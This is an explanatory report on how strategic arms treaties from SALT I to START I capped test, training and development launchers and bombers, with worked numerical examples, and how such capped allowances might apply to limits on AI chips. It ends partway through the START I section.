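# Capped allowances for test, training and development items in strategic arms treaties, and their use for AI chips

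## What are test and training allowances, and why do limits need them?

Strategic arms treaties limit the long-range nuclear missiles and bombers that two powers hold against each other, or the defences against those missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first ones in 1972, and the last one, between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. All of them included some provision for equipment that is used to test weapons or train crews and is separate from the operational force. Such a provision is a test or training allowance. If it has its own limit or rules, it is a *capped allowance*, meaning a number of items that a state may keep for a stated purpose.

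A state that keeps missiles has to fire one now and then to check that old missiles still work, test new designs and give crews practice. A treaty that left no room for this would slowly disarm both sides as missiles deteriorated and crews lacked experience, which neither government had agreed to. Tests also helped each side monitor the other. Some characteristics of a weapon show up only in testing, so monitoring the other side's test programme was an important part of verification, according to the history of the SALT II treaty on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

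A launcher that can fire a test missile can usually fire an armed one. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, the US government's commentary on the terms used in the 1991 START I treaty, defines an ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile) launcher as "a device intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM". A launcher used for tests also fits this definition. With some exceptions, START I classed a launcher as a *test launcher* because it was located inside a test range.

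A *training launcher* is used only to train crews. The mobile kind is a full-scale model that cannot launch anything. The silo kind is a full-scale silo, safeguarded mostly by rules that bar the owner from launching a missile from it or putting a real one inside.

### The terms of a missile limit

The treaties define an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, a figure based on the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the Soviet Union. For an SLBM (submarine-launched ballistic missile), negotiators chose a threshold of 600 kilometres to exclude tactical naval weapons. An ICBM is launched from either a *silo launcher*, which is fixed in the ground, or a *mobile launcher*, which raises and fires the missile from a truck, trailer or railcar. A *heavy bomber* is, roughly, a bomber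 that can fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling or that carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A *test heavy bomber* is used for flight testing and based only at sites the treaty permits.

Most of the limits apply to launchers, because satellites can find a silo far more easily than a missile in a shed. Satellites are the main part of what the treaties call *national technical means*, a state's own tools for monitoring the other side. In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the first treaty text to limit offensive missiles, each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal anything from them.

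A limit also needs a *counting rule*, which fixes how much one object adds to the total. Under START I, almost every launcher counted as holding one missile, and every such missile counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for its type, even if it carried fewer. The US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) noted in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* that empty silos still counted as deployed launchers after the United States deactivated its Peacekeeper ICBM, as did 96 launch tubes on four converted submarines, even though the tubes could no longer hold an SLBM. For bombers, the rule could undercount. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to twenty such missiles, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) explained in *The New START Treaty*. The parties accepted these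 errors to get a rule that each could check without looking inside every missile.

The *overall ceiling* is a treaty's main limit on a class of arms, separate from the limit on any one exempted category. START I had an overall ceiling of 1,600 missiles (with their launchers) and bombers. New START (2010) had a ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, and within it a limit of 700 on deployed missiles and bombers. "Deployed" means roughly "in operational service": a launcher with a missile in it, or a nuclear-armed bomber at its air base. The rest were *non-deployed*, which meant they were out of service but still counted toward the ceiling. Empty silos and bombers under repair were non-deployed. Test launchers, training launchers and test heavy bombers were always non-deployed, and this applied to a test launcher even when it had a missile inside.

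Non-deployed items matter because a side could use them for *breakout*, a rapid move above a treaty limit with items it already has. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives breakout as the reason for the ceiling of 800. A side at both limits could have put at most about a hundred more launchers or bombers into service. Missiles would not have been the constraint, because New START did not limit the number of spare ones and required only that they stay at declared kinds of facility or in transit between them.

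### Three ways to treat a test launcher

Take an invented treaty with a ceiling of 100 launchers, and a state that wants 10 launchers for testing.

If a treaty limits a state to 100 launchers but does not count test launchers, the state can hold 100 operational launchers and as many test launchers as it chooses. With 40 test launchers, it would have 140 launchers without breaking the treaty. If the treaty sets a separate limit of 10 test launchers, the state can have at most 110 in total. If test launchers count under the overall ceiling, the total cannot exceed 100, and each test launcher takes the place of an operational one, so a state with 10 test launchers could have only 90 operational launchers.

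Now suppose the state changes its mind about the treaty and puts an armed missile in every test launcher. Where test launchers went uncounted, it has 140 launchers ready to fire, or however many it had the patience to build. With the separate limit it has 110. With everything under the ceiling it has 100, exactly the number the other side had already accepted. (If the invented treaty also held operational launchers to 90, the state would still gain ten on that narrower limit, which is the New START arrangement in miniature.)

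The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used all three methods. The text of SALT II reprinted by the US National Academies makes ICBM test and training launchers an exception to the aggregate numbers, so they went uncounted. START I had separate limits for them, and New START counted them under its ceiling of 800. Uncounted launchers could still be restricted. In the Interim Agreement, the two sides promised "no significant increase" in test and training launchers but set no number. New START combined two of the methods for test heavy bombers, which counted under the 800 and also had their own limit of ten.

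Which method is best depends on how tight the ceiling is. Leaving test launchers uncounted takes the least negotiation, but it gives each side a reason to label other launchers as test launchers. A separate limit removes most of that incentive, but the parties must agree on a number, on what marks an item as a test item, and on some way to check. Counting test launchers under the ceiling makes the label nearly irrelevant to the total, which helps when each side suspects the other of mislabelling. However, each test launcher then takes a place that a launcher in service could have filled. Ten test launchers would use a tenth of a ceiling of 100 but less than one percent of START I's 1,600, so the same testing programme is a much greater burden on a small force. A state under a very low ceiling might test too little or refuse to sign.

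### What a limit on AI chips would count

Recent proposals for international AI agreements include limits on chips. Any such limit would face the same problem, because somebody has to test the chips and the models that run on them.

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training an AI model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on data) consists mostly of such calculations, as does running the model afterwards. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, is rated at about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training.

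The size of a training run is its total FLOP. With round, invented figures, 10,000 H100s that run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their rated speed perform

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of total computing power. The *H100-equivalent* is a unit that corrects for this by weighting each chip by its computing performance relative to one H100. A chip with three times the performance counts as three, and 2,000 chips with half the performance count as 1,000. The result depends somewhat on the number format used for the comparison, because newer chips gain more speed in some formats than in others.

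FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, and this difference matters for exemptions. A ceiling on launchers limits capacity because it counts the launchers a state holds, however seldom the state fires them. A ceiling on chips would work the same way. It would add up all the chips in a country or company, busy or idle, each at its value in H100-equivalents. This resembles the counting rules in START I, which gave every item of a type a standard value. A limit on the FLOP of a training run would instead apply to use. An exemption from that limit would cover a particular job, whereas a chip exempted from a ceiling could later be used for another job.

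Three kinds of computing resources are candidates for a capped allowance. A *validation pool* is the chips that a chipmaker keeps to test a design and the systems built from it. *Sample boards* are circuit boards with a new chip on them, which the maker gives or lends to outside developers before or around the chip's release. *Evaluation computing* is the chips and running time used to measure what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

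Like the test launcher, all of these can do the same work as the items being limited. Apart from any faults in an early sample, a chip on a test bench does the same arithmetic as an identical chip in a data centre. Chips have no ready counterpart to the mobile training launcher, a model that cannot fire, unless the maker disables part of the chip. A chip with parts disabled may be of little use for testing the whole.

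### The five agreements

The experience with missiles comes from five agreements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969, produced two of them, the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences. Both are dated 26 May 1972 (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). SALT I properly refers to both agreements, but it often means only the Interim Agreement, as it does in the table.

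| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Binding, for a term of five years |
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | Binding until the United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | A political commitment, which the United States ended in May 1986 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | Binding until it expired on 5 December 2009 |
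| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | Binding until it expired on 5 February 2026; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

SALT II differs from the other treaties in that neither side ratified it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Later in 1980 he announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a similar statement. The arrangement lasted until 26 May 1986, when President Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violations, declared that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on the SALT limits. SALT II's provisions on test launchers therefore never bound either side as treaty law, and their record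 only shows how such provisions worked under a promise that either side could drop at will.

The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021 for the five years its text allowed. In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation (Salon, *We're at risk of an arms race*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals (NPR, *For the first time in decades*, 2026).

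In a podcast episode from that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. Those six months have passed. On 5 August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a time, that Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were holding no talks.

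## How did the agreements of the 1970s limit testing equipment?

The Interim Agreement of 1972 was a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as essentially a holding action, which limited competition in offensive arms while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement. Its first article barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The article made no exception for test silos, so on a literal reading a new silo at a test range would have violated it.

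### "No significant increase" in 1972

The exception is in the papers attached to the agreement, which Pitt County Schools' *SALT I Text* reproduces. They include a list of agreed statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled on 26 May 1972. In Agreed Statement D, the two sides promised "no significant increase" in test and training launchers for land-based and submarine missiles. They made the same promise separately for test and training launchers built for modern heavy ICBMs. They also agreed to build or convert ICBM launchers at test ranges only for testing and training.

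The word "significant" implies that a small increase was acceptable, which loosened the freeze. The promise about test ranges kept a side from using the looser rule to build an operational silo. Heavy ICBMs, the largest class, were counted separately because a side could otherwise have converted test launchers for small missiles into launchers for big ones without raising its total. In practice this concerned the Soviet Union, whose SS-9 missile most worried American negotiators at the time.

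Nobody defined "significant" for test launchers, which is odd because the same delegations defined it for silos. Agreed Statement C barred either side from "significantly" increasing the dimensions of its silos when it modernised them. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, said this meant an increase of no more than 10–15 percent of the present dimensions, and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that the Soviet side understood it the same way. Smith's definition referred only to silo dimensions, so a government that wanted more test launchers could have argued that the 10–15 percent limit did not apply to them. Against this, one could argue that a word used in two neighbouring statements should mean the same in both.

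The Soviet SS-19 missile showed how much a missing definition could matter. In 1972 the delegations failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States issued its own statement that it would count any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet side never accepted this and later deployed the SS-19, which was well above the American threshold but broke no agreed rule. Sidney Graybeal represented the United States until 1976 on the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva to deal with compliance questions. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he told senators that unilateral statements carried no weight with the Soviets and that only the letter of an agreement counted. Statement D was on firmer ground than the American statement on heavy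 missiles because both sides had initialled it, but its text did not include a number.

The promise to build at test ranges only for testing raised the separate problem of telling what a silo was for. The two governments argued about this over silos elsewhere. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. If they were missile launchers, they violated the freeze. The Soviet Union said they were hardened launch-control posts, and the United States eventually agreed, but it did not close the matter until early 1977.

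At about that time the United States observed a large net over an ICBM test launcher that the Soviet Union was converting at one of its ranges. According to a State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted with its hearing, the United States objected that the net hid the work from satellites and could prevent it from verifying that the silo stayed within the agreed dimensions. The Soviet Union maintained that the relevant provisions did not apply to this activity, but it removed the net anyway. Each side, then, could probably count the other's test launchers, but changes to an individual launcher were easier to hide.

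### The 15 percent rule in SALT II

SALT II kept the phrase "no significant increase" and defined a significant increase as 15 percent or more. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* includes a draft of the treaty dated 13 November 1975, in which Article VII already has nearly its final form. The United States had proposed new wording that October, with the 15 percent definition in an agreed statement. The Soviet delegation accepted it on 29 October, more than three and a half years before the two leaders signed the treaty. At that point the delegations still disagreed about what counted as a heavy bomber, so test launchers were evidently one of the easier subjects.

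The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the signed text. Article III set an overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Article VII exempted ICBM and SLBM launchers "used only for testing or training", along with launchers for space vehicles. An understanding attached to Article II also exempted test and training launchers from the treaty's lower limits on launchers for missiles with MIRVs, which are several warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Much of the important detail on testing is in the understandings and agreed statements, which appear beneath the articles in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979).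 One of them extends "testing" to research and development.

A side with 40 test and training launchers could build five more, an increase of 12.5 percent. It could not build six, because that would be an increase of exactly 15 percent, and the definition starts at 15. The rule was stricter for small pools. A side with seven launchers could add one, but a side with six could not, because that would be an increase of almost 17 percent.

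Launchers for heavy ICBMs again had their own count. If eight of the 40 launchers were for heavy missiles, the side could add one heavy launcher (12.5 percent) but not two (25 percent), even though two more would increase the whole pool by only 5 percent.

The rule also leaves a question about what the 15 percent applies to. A side that went from 40 to 45 might later build six more and claim that, measured from 45, this was an increase of only about 13 percent. If that argument were valid, the pool could grow indefinitely:

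| Round of building | Most launchers allowed, if every increase counts from the first 40 | Most launchers allowed, if each increase counts from the latest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 51 |
| 3 | 45 | 58 |
| 4 | 45 | 66 |
| 5 | 45 | 75 |

The treaty text does not make clear which column is right, but the fixed reading is probably better. Article VII has no waiting period between increases, so under the other reading a side could have made all five in a single year, and the clause would have limited almost nothing. Statement D in 1972 also applied to "the period of the Interim Agreement", which suggests one total for the whole term. SALT II dropped those words, but it also had a set term, which ran to the end of 1985.

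A fixed reading needs a starting number, though, and the treaty does not have one. The two governments agreed to keep a shared data base of their forces and update it at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. None of the ten categories in the data base was for test or training launchers. By contrast, Article IV limited any increase in a silo's "original" volume to 32 percent, and an agreed statement tied "original" to 26 May 1972 or the day the silo became operational, whichever was later. Article VII has no such date, so each side would have had to rely on its own count of the other's test launchers, taken on a day of its own choosing, and argue its case in the Commission.

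In 1979 Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that clear definitions were essential, but that too much precision could backfire, because an exact limit encourages the other side to design around it. General language often left more room to challenge the other side's actions. By that reasoning, the United States could have complained about a forty-third test launcher under the 1972 wording, but not until the forty-sixth under SALT II. The argument has some force, but vague wording would also have let the Soviet Union insist that 50 launchers was not a significant increase. In the SS-19 case, the lack of a definition helped the side that was building. A numerical limit seems better for something as easy to count as a silo, provided that it comes with a starting point.

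### Conversion and test ranges

Besides the percentage, Article VII included a permanent ban on converting a test, training or space launcher into one that counted under the ceiling. The ban applied even if the owner had room under the ceiling or scrapped an operational launcher to make room. A side therefore could not hold test launchers in reserve to convert into operational ones later.

The treaty named the existing ICBM test ranges, which were near Santa Maria in California and at Cape Canaveral in Florida for the United States, and in the areas of Tyura-Tam and Plesetskaya for the Soviet Union. If a side replaced a test launcher at a range, the new one also had to be at a range. A side could test ICBMs at another range but had to notify the Commission of the location. This rule was weaker than the one in the ABM Treaty because it did not require the other side's consent. START I later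 went further by setting fixed numbers.

Naming the test ranges helped observers because a side could not easily pass off an unexpected silo elsewhere as a replacement test launcher. It also helped define which ICBM launches a side had to announce in advance. Single launches from test ranges or deployment areas were exempt if they were not planned to go beyond the side's own territory. Much ordinary testing could therefore go ahead without notice, particularly in a country as wide as the Soviet Union.

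In SALT II, the parties also agreed not to cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification by national technical means, and they confirmed that the ban on deliberate concealment applied to testing.

### The eighteen launchers at Tyura-Tam

Eighteen Soviet launchers did not fit the scheme because they were operational weapons based at a test range. They were launchers for fractional orbital missiles at Tyura-Tam, the site in Kazakhstan now better known as Baikonur. Such a missile puts its warhead into a low orbit, then brakes it so that it comes down before completing one circuit of the Earth. It could approach the United States from the south, away from the early-warning radars that faced north. The Soviet Union tested the system at Tyura-Tam, then based it there, and never built operational launchers for it anywhere else.

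The eighteen launchers did not count as test launchers just because of their location, since Article VII covered only launchers used exclusively for testing or training. Article IX banned fractional orbital missiles, but under an attached understanding the ban did not require either side to dismantle existing launchers. The negotiators therefore wrote a separate arrangement for the eighteen, which is among the understandings in the Federation of American Scientists text.

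The Soviet Union was to dismantle or destroy twelve of the launchers, starting when the treaty entered into force and finishing within eight months, and it could not replace them. It could convert the other six into launchers for testing missiles undergoing modernisation, but it had to remove and destroy the orbital missiles first. Until it converted these six launchers, it could carry out only the normal maintenance of an empty launcher on them.

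The six then came under Article VII and were subject to the percentage rule. Six more test launchers are an increase of exactly 15 percent for a side that has 40, so the Soviet Union would have needed at least 41 already for the conversion to count as an insignificant increase. With 40 or fewer, it would have had to retire some other test launchers or argue that the understanding permitted these six regardless of the percentage. That argument looks sound to the extent that a specific permission normally prevails over a general limit, but the text does not state this exemption explicitly.

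The two sides still had to agree on what "dismantled" meant for the twelve launchers. They had faced the same question under the Interim Agreement, where their procedures for old ICBM launchers aimed to make restoring a silo take longer than building a new one. Making restoration slow mattered more at a test range than elsewhere, because the people and equipment for launching missiles would still be close by.

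SALT II never entered into force, so the eight-month period never began, but the Soviet Union still retired the orbital missiles in the early 1980s.

### Sixteen test aircraft

SALT II allowed each side to equip up to sixteen airplanes, including prototypes of new bombers, to carry long-range cruise missiles (those with a range above 600 kilometres) or air-launched ballistic missiles for testing only. These airplanes did not count under the overall ceiling. The allowance, set out in an agreed statement, was an exception to Article VIII, which barred both sides from flight-testing such missiles from any aircraft other than a bomber and from converting other aircraft to carry them. The ban addressed the worry that transport planes, which both countries had in large numbers, could each carry many missiles. The exception was made because engineers often want to test a new missile from whatever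 aircraft is convenient.

The sixteen aircraft could include converted aircraft that were not bombers, bombers of types equipped for the missiles, and a few older aircraft already used to test long-range cruise missiles before 7 March 1979. Some could have been fully capable weapons. If all sixteen had been B-52s fitted for twenty cruise missiles each, the most the treaty allowed on that type, they could have carried 320 missiles. Still, sixteen aircraft are less than 1 percent of a ceiling of 2,250.

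Each of the sixteen aircraft had to have what the treaty calls "functionally related observable differences", which are features visible to satellites that indicate whether an airplane can do a particular job. A stripe of paint would not qualify, because it doesn't affect whether an aircraft can carry missiles. The differences had to distinguish a test aircraft from otherwise identical aircraft that could not carry them. This served both sides, because a single test aircraft that looked like an ordinary transport could have put the whole transport fleet under suspicion. Aircraft from before March 1979 had six months from entry into force to acquire such differences, after which their owner had to stop using any that still lacked them for these tests.

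Each side also had to report the number of test aircraft, by type, at the first regular session of the Commission after it had used one for testing. Neither side had a comparable duty for test launchers. A likely reason is that aircraft, unlike silos, can leave their bases within an hour.

Under the strictest provision, a side could replace one of its sixteen test aircraft only if an accident had destroyed it or the side had dismantled or destroyed it. Without this rule, a side could equip four new airplanes for cruise missiles each year, add them to the pool and move four older ones out, still fitted for the missiles. The pool would never exceed sixteen, but after five years the side would have 36 such aircraft, twenty of them outside the pool. With the rule, the total stays at sixteen however often the side replaces its aircraft.

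The parties foresaw that an owner might convert a test aircraft so that it could no longer carry the missiles, and they left the Commission to set the procedure for removing it from the sixteen. The effect of this provision would have depended largely on how thorough the conversion had to be. A similar replacement rule could apply to any pool of movable equipment, including computer chips.

### Fifteen launchers under the ABM Treaty

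The ABM Treaty capped test launchers from the start. It limited each side's working missile defence to a small number of launchers and radars in permitted areas. Article IV exempted systems and components used for development or testing from those limits, as long as they were at "current or additionally agreed test ranges". But each side could have no more than fifteen ABM launchers across all its test ranges, so opening another range would not have allowed it more launchers.

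The exemption did not cover sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences. Article V banned both sides from developing or testing these systems anywhere, including at test ranges.

The limit of fifteen forced some reductions. Soon after the signing in 1972, the Soviet Union dismantled several excess launchers at its test range. Two years later the two sides agreed on detailed procedures for such work, and the Soviet Union reported that it had followed them. According to the State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record, American intelligence found that the dismantling of several launchers did not fully meet the procedures. The United States raised the inaccurate reporting because it wanted the next report to be accurate, but it acknowledged that the launchers had been out of action since before the procedures existed and that reactivating them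 would have had no strategic significance.

A more serious dispute arose after the United States saw signs in 1973 and 1974 that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles on their way into an ABM test range. The treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country with hundreds of air-defence sites could otherwise have upgraded them into a missile defence. The Soviet side replied that it had done no such testing, and that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or measurement. This was hard to refute, because the United States had itself said in April 1972 that it would exempt radars used for those purposes.

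The State Department considered the activity ambiguous. The radar might have been taking precise measurements of test flights, or the tracking might have been the first step in an upgrade, although an upgrade would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system. The tracking stopped shortly after the United States complained. Graybeal listed this case first among the compliance questions that mattered to American security. The case also explains why he distrusted precise limits. His example was the phrase "in an ABM mode", which he thought would have been easier to evade if it had included numbers.

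### Was Kamchatka a test range?

Article IV capped launchers at test ranges but not radars, so whether a radar was allowed depended on whether its site was a test range. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, in the impact area for its test ICBMs. The United States identified it as an ABM radar. If Kamchatka was not a "current" test range in 1972, the Soviet Union had set up a new one without American agreement.

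The American case rested on a list of both countries' ABM test ranges, which the American delegation had given the Soviet delegation shortly before the negotiations ended in 1972. Kamchatka was not on it. The Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected the list, but had said that national technical means would prevent any misunderstanding. They did not prevent the dispute over Kamchatka.

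The Soviet Union argued that a range with radar instruments already existed on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed. The United States had to concede that this argument had some merit, because an older type of ABM radar had been there at the time. The Soviet government offered to treat Kamchatka as a current range.

The United States accepted this and pressed for a clearer settlement. The dispute ended with the Soviet side acknowledging that its only two ranges were Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, its main ABM range in Kazakhstan. The delegations could have completed this list of ranges in 1972. The Commission also agreed on a clarification of how a side could establish another range.

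Neither government seems to have argued that Kamchatka was a working defence. The State Department judged that the new radar's location had no strategic significance, but raised the issue to set the record straight. A radar cannot intercept anything by itself, and even the full fifteen launchers would have made a thin defence; the Soviet system around Moscow had 64.

The knowledge the Soviet Union gained at its test ranges was potentially more important than the equipment it kept there. Howard Stoertz, the CIA's senior officer for strategic affairs, told the same hearing that the Moscow system had taken roughly seven to nine years to complete. The Soviet Union was now testing a newer system whose individual sites it could build in about six months. He thought the purpose was to deter the United States from abandoning the treaty and to be ready if either side did. The State Department added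 that a nationwide defence of this type would still take years. All of this was legal because the new components, though quick to install, were not mobile. The cap on test launchers limited the equipment at the ranges, but not how fast a side could build once it had finished testing.

### Fort Greely

The question of whether a test site could be a working defence came up in 2001. The administration of George W. Bush planned to build five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, an army post in the interior of Alaska, as part of a large test area around the Pacific. The difficulty was the site, because the American ranges on the 1972 list were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The number of silos was well below the limit of fifteen. That July the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the test programme would conflict with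 the treaty within months rather than years.

Defence officials argued that the existing ranges were too confined for realistic tests, and that silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, would teach them how to build, maintain and communicate with interceptors in the conditions where they might operate. They also said openly that the silos could provide a rudimentary defence in an emergency, perhaps by 2004, which critics took as an admission that the silos were more than test equipment. The Pentagon did not plan to fire test interceptors from Fort Greely, because spent boosters could fall on inhabited land, and critics argued that a silo that held an interceptor but never launched one in a test was a deployed weapon.

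Both descriptions of the site could be true, and Article IV did not say how to treat a launcher with two purposes. It covered components "used for development or testing", without the word "only" that SALT II later applied to test launchers for offensive missiles. An American lawyer could have argued from that difference that a launcher with a second purpose still qualified, but the administration would still have needed Russia's agreement to a new range.

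The government never had to make that case, because President Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001. The army broke ground for the silos in June 2002, within days of the treaty's end. The first interceptor went into its silo in 2004, by which time the government was calling Fort Greely an operational missile defence site.

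## What did START I allow, and where?

The ABM Treaty exempted launchers according to their use, so the argument over Fort Greely was about what the silos were for. START I, which the two sides signed ten years before that argument, relied mainly on location, so its definition of a test range mattered a great deal. The treaty's annex of definitions, on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes a test range as a designated area of land, other than a missile base, from which a side launches ICBMs or SLBMs.

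This left less room to argue about what counted as a test launcher. A silo in an ordinary missile field counted toward the overall ceiling of 1,600 even if its owner used it only for test launches, and a launcher at a test range counted as a test launcher even if it held an armed missile. SALT II had needed a separate arrangement for the eighteen Soviet launchers at Tyura-Tam. Under START I, they would have taken up eighteen places in the allowance for test launchers, although the treaty also banned the orbital missiles they were built for.

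A definition by location alone would have made evasion easier, because a side could have filled its test ranges with operational launchers. START I limited this risk by also setting fixed numbers, whereas SALT II had only a percentage and no starting total.

### The limits in Article IV

Article IV sets the limits on test and training equipment. The table follows the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website, and years count from the treaty's entry into force in December 1994.

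| Equipment | Limit, years 1–7 | Limit from year 8 | Permitted places | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test launchers | 25 | 20 | Test ranges | Part of the total for test launchers |
| Mobile test launchers | 20 | 20 | Test ranges | Part of the same total; rail launchers may make short test trips |
| All test launchers | 45 | 40 | Test ranges | Must meet the fixed and mobile limits too |
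| ICBMs and SLBMs at test ranges | 35 | 25 | Test ranges | Most missiles of withdrawn types do not count |
| Silo and mobile training launchers | 60 | 60 | Silo kind: silo missile bases and training facilities | Training models only; no launches |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers at training facilities | 40 | 40 | Training facilities | Training models only |
| Test heavy bombers | 20 | 20 | Flight test centres and bomber factories | May be able to deliver nuclear weapons |
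| Non-nuclear, former and training heavy bombers, together | 75 | 75 | Training bombers: bomber training facilities | No nuclear weapons |

A "former heavy bomber" is a reconnaissance, tanker or jamming aircraft that shares its airframe with a heavy bomber but carries no bombs or air-to-surface missiles. The article had a separate allowance for launchers that put satellites into space. The parties later adjusted that allowance, according to a US Department of Defense list of their agreements.

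Two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The limit of 60 included mobile training launchers, which are only models, while the limit of 40 applied to real mobile launchers that crews could practise on with a dummy missile inside.

START I used "non-deployed" a little differently from New START. A mobile launcher was non-deployed if it held no missile, or if it was a test launcher, loaded or empty. Article IV allowed each side 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, including at most 18 for rail missiles. Mobile test launchers and real launchers at training facilities counted toward the 110. A side with the maximum 20 test launchers and 40 launchers at training facilities could have 50 more in storage, under repair or on the move.

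If a side had filled every test and training allowance in year eight and then armed everything, it would have had 40 test launchers, 60 training silos, 40 mobile launchers from its training facilities and 20 test heavy bombers. That total of 160, a tenth of the overall ceiling, assumes that all 60 silos worked and none were models. The real figure would almost certainly have been lower, because some training launchers were likely to be models and the side would have needed missiles for the rest. With only 25 missiles at its ranges, it could not have loaded all 40 test launchers without bringing in more. No missile could carry more than ten warheads, so those 25 would have had at most 250, about 4 percent of the 6,000 that the treaty allowed each side.

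### A check in the eighth year

Take a side with 22 fixed and 18 mobile test launchers.

| Test launchers | Held | Limit in year five | Limit in year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22 | 25 | 20 |
| Mobile | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 45 | 40 |

In year five this side is within every limit. In year eight it still meets the total limit of 40, but it is in violation because it has two fixed launchers too many. Its two unused places for mobile launchers cannot offset the excess, because a side could not trade one kind for the other. It has to get rid of two fixed launchers, and may then add two mobile ones to return to 40.

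The total limit was redundant. The separate limits of 25 and 20 on the two kinds of launcher add up to 45, and the later limits of 20 and 20 add up to 40, so a side that met both separate limits always met the total as well. The negotiators probably wanted separate limits because, with only a total, a side could have put its whole allowance into mobile launchers, which can leave a range overnight.

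The reduction after seven years therefore applied only to fixed launchers. The two sides had the same seven years to cut their operational forces to 1,600, with interim ceilings of 2,100 after three years and 1,900 after five, but there was no interim step for test launchers.

A new silo became subject to the treaty's limits when builders finished excavating and pouring concrete, or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came first.

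### Why the numbers were capped

The US government explained the limits in an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. Missiles at test ranges could have reinforced the operational force, so the treaty limited them to a number "appropriate for testing purposes". The limits on launchers had the same aim. The analysis notes that the cuts in test launchers parallel those in test-range missiles, but does not explain why a testing programme needs 45 launchers rather than 30 or 60.

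The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* gives a reason for one small number, the four full-scale silo models allowed at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Engineers there used the models for development work. Some could hold more than one type of missile, and without a special provision they might have counted as operational silos. The sides allowed four so that the United States could support all four of its ICBM types at once. Hill had three models at the time. The models also counted toward the 60 training launchers allowed, so the exception did not increase the total.

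Existing practice shaped at least one other limit. At a silo base, a side could keep either two spare missiles of each type with six sets of loading equipment, or four spare missiles with two sets. The Americans normally kept two, and the negotiators allowed both options to accommodate Soviet practice. Existing practice may also explain the figures of 45 and 60, though that is a guess.

The size of the bomber allowance seems to depend partly on what the aircraft could do. The 75 non-nuclear, former and training bombers were restricted in the weapons they could carry. Test heavy bombers had no such restriction and might be fully capable of delivering nuclear weapons, but each side could have only 20 of them. Twenty American bombers with twenty cruise missiles each would have carried 400 weapons, none of which counted toward the limit of 6,000.

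### A hundred kilometres from the nearest base

A country could take a missile from a test range to a base and load it into a launcher that had just fired. START I banned rapid reload, which it defined as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four. Article IV also made reloading harder by keeping spare missiles away from launchers, which is why a silo base could have only a few spares.

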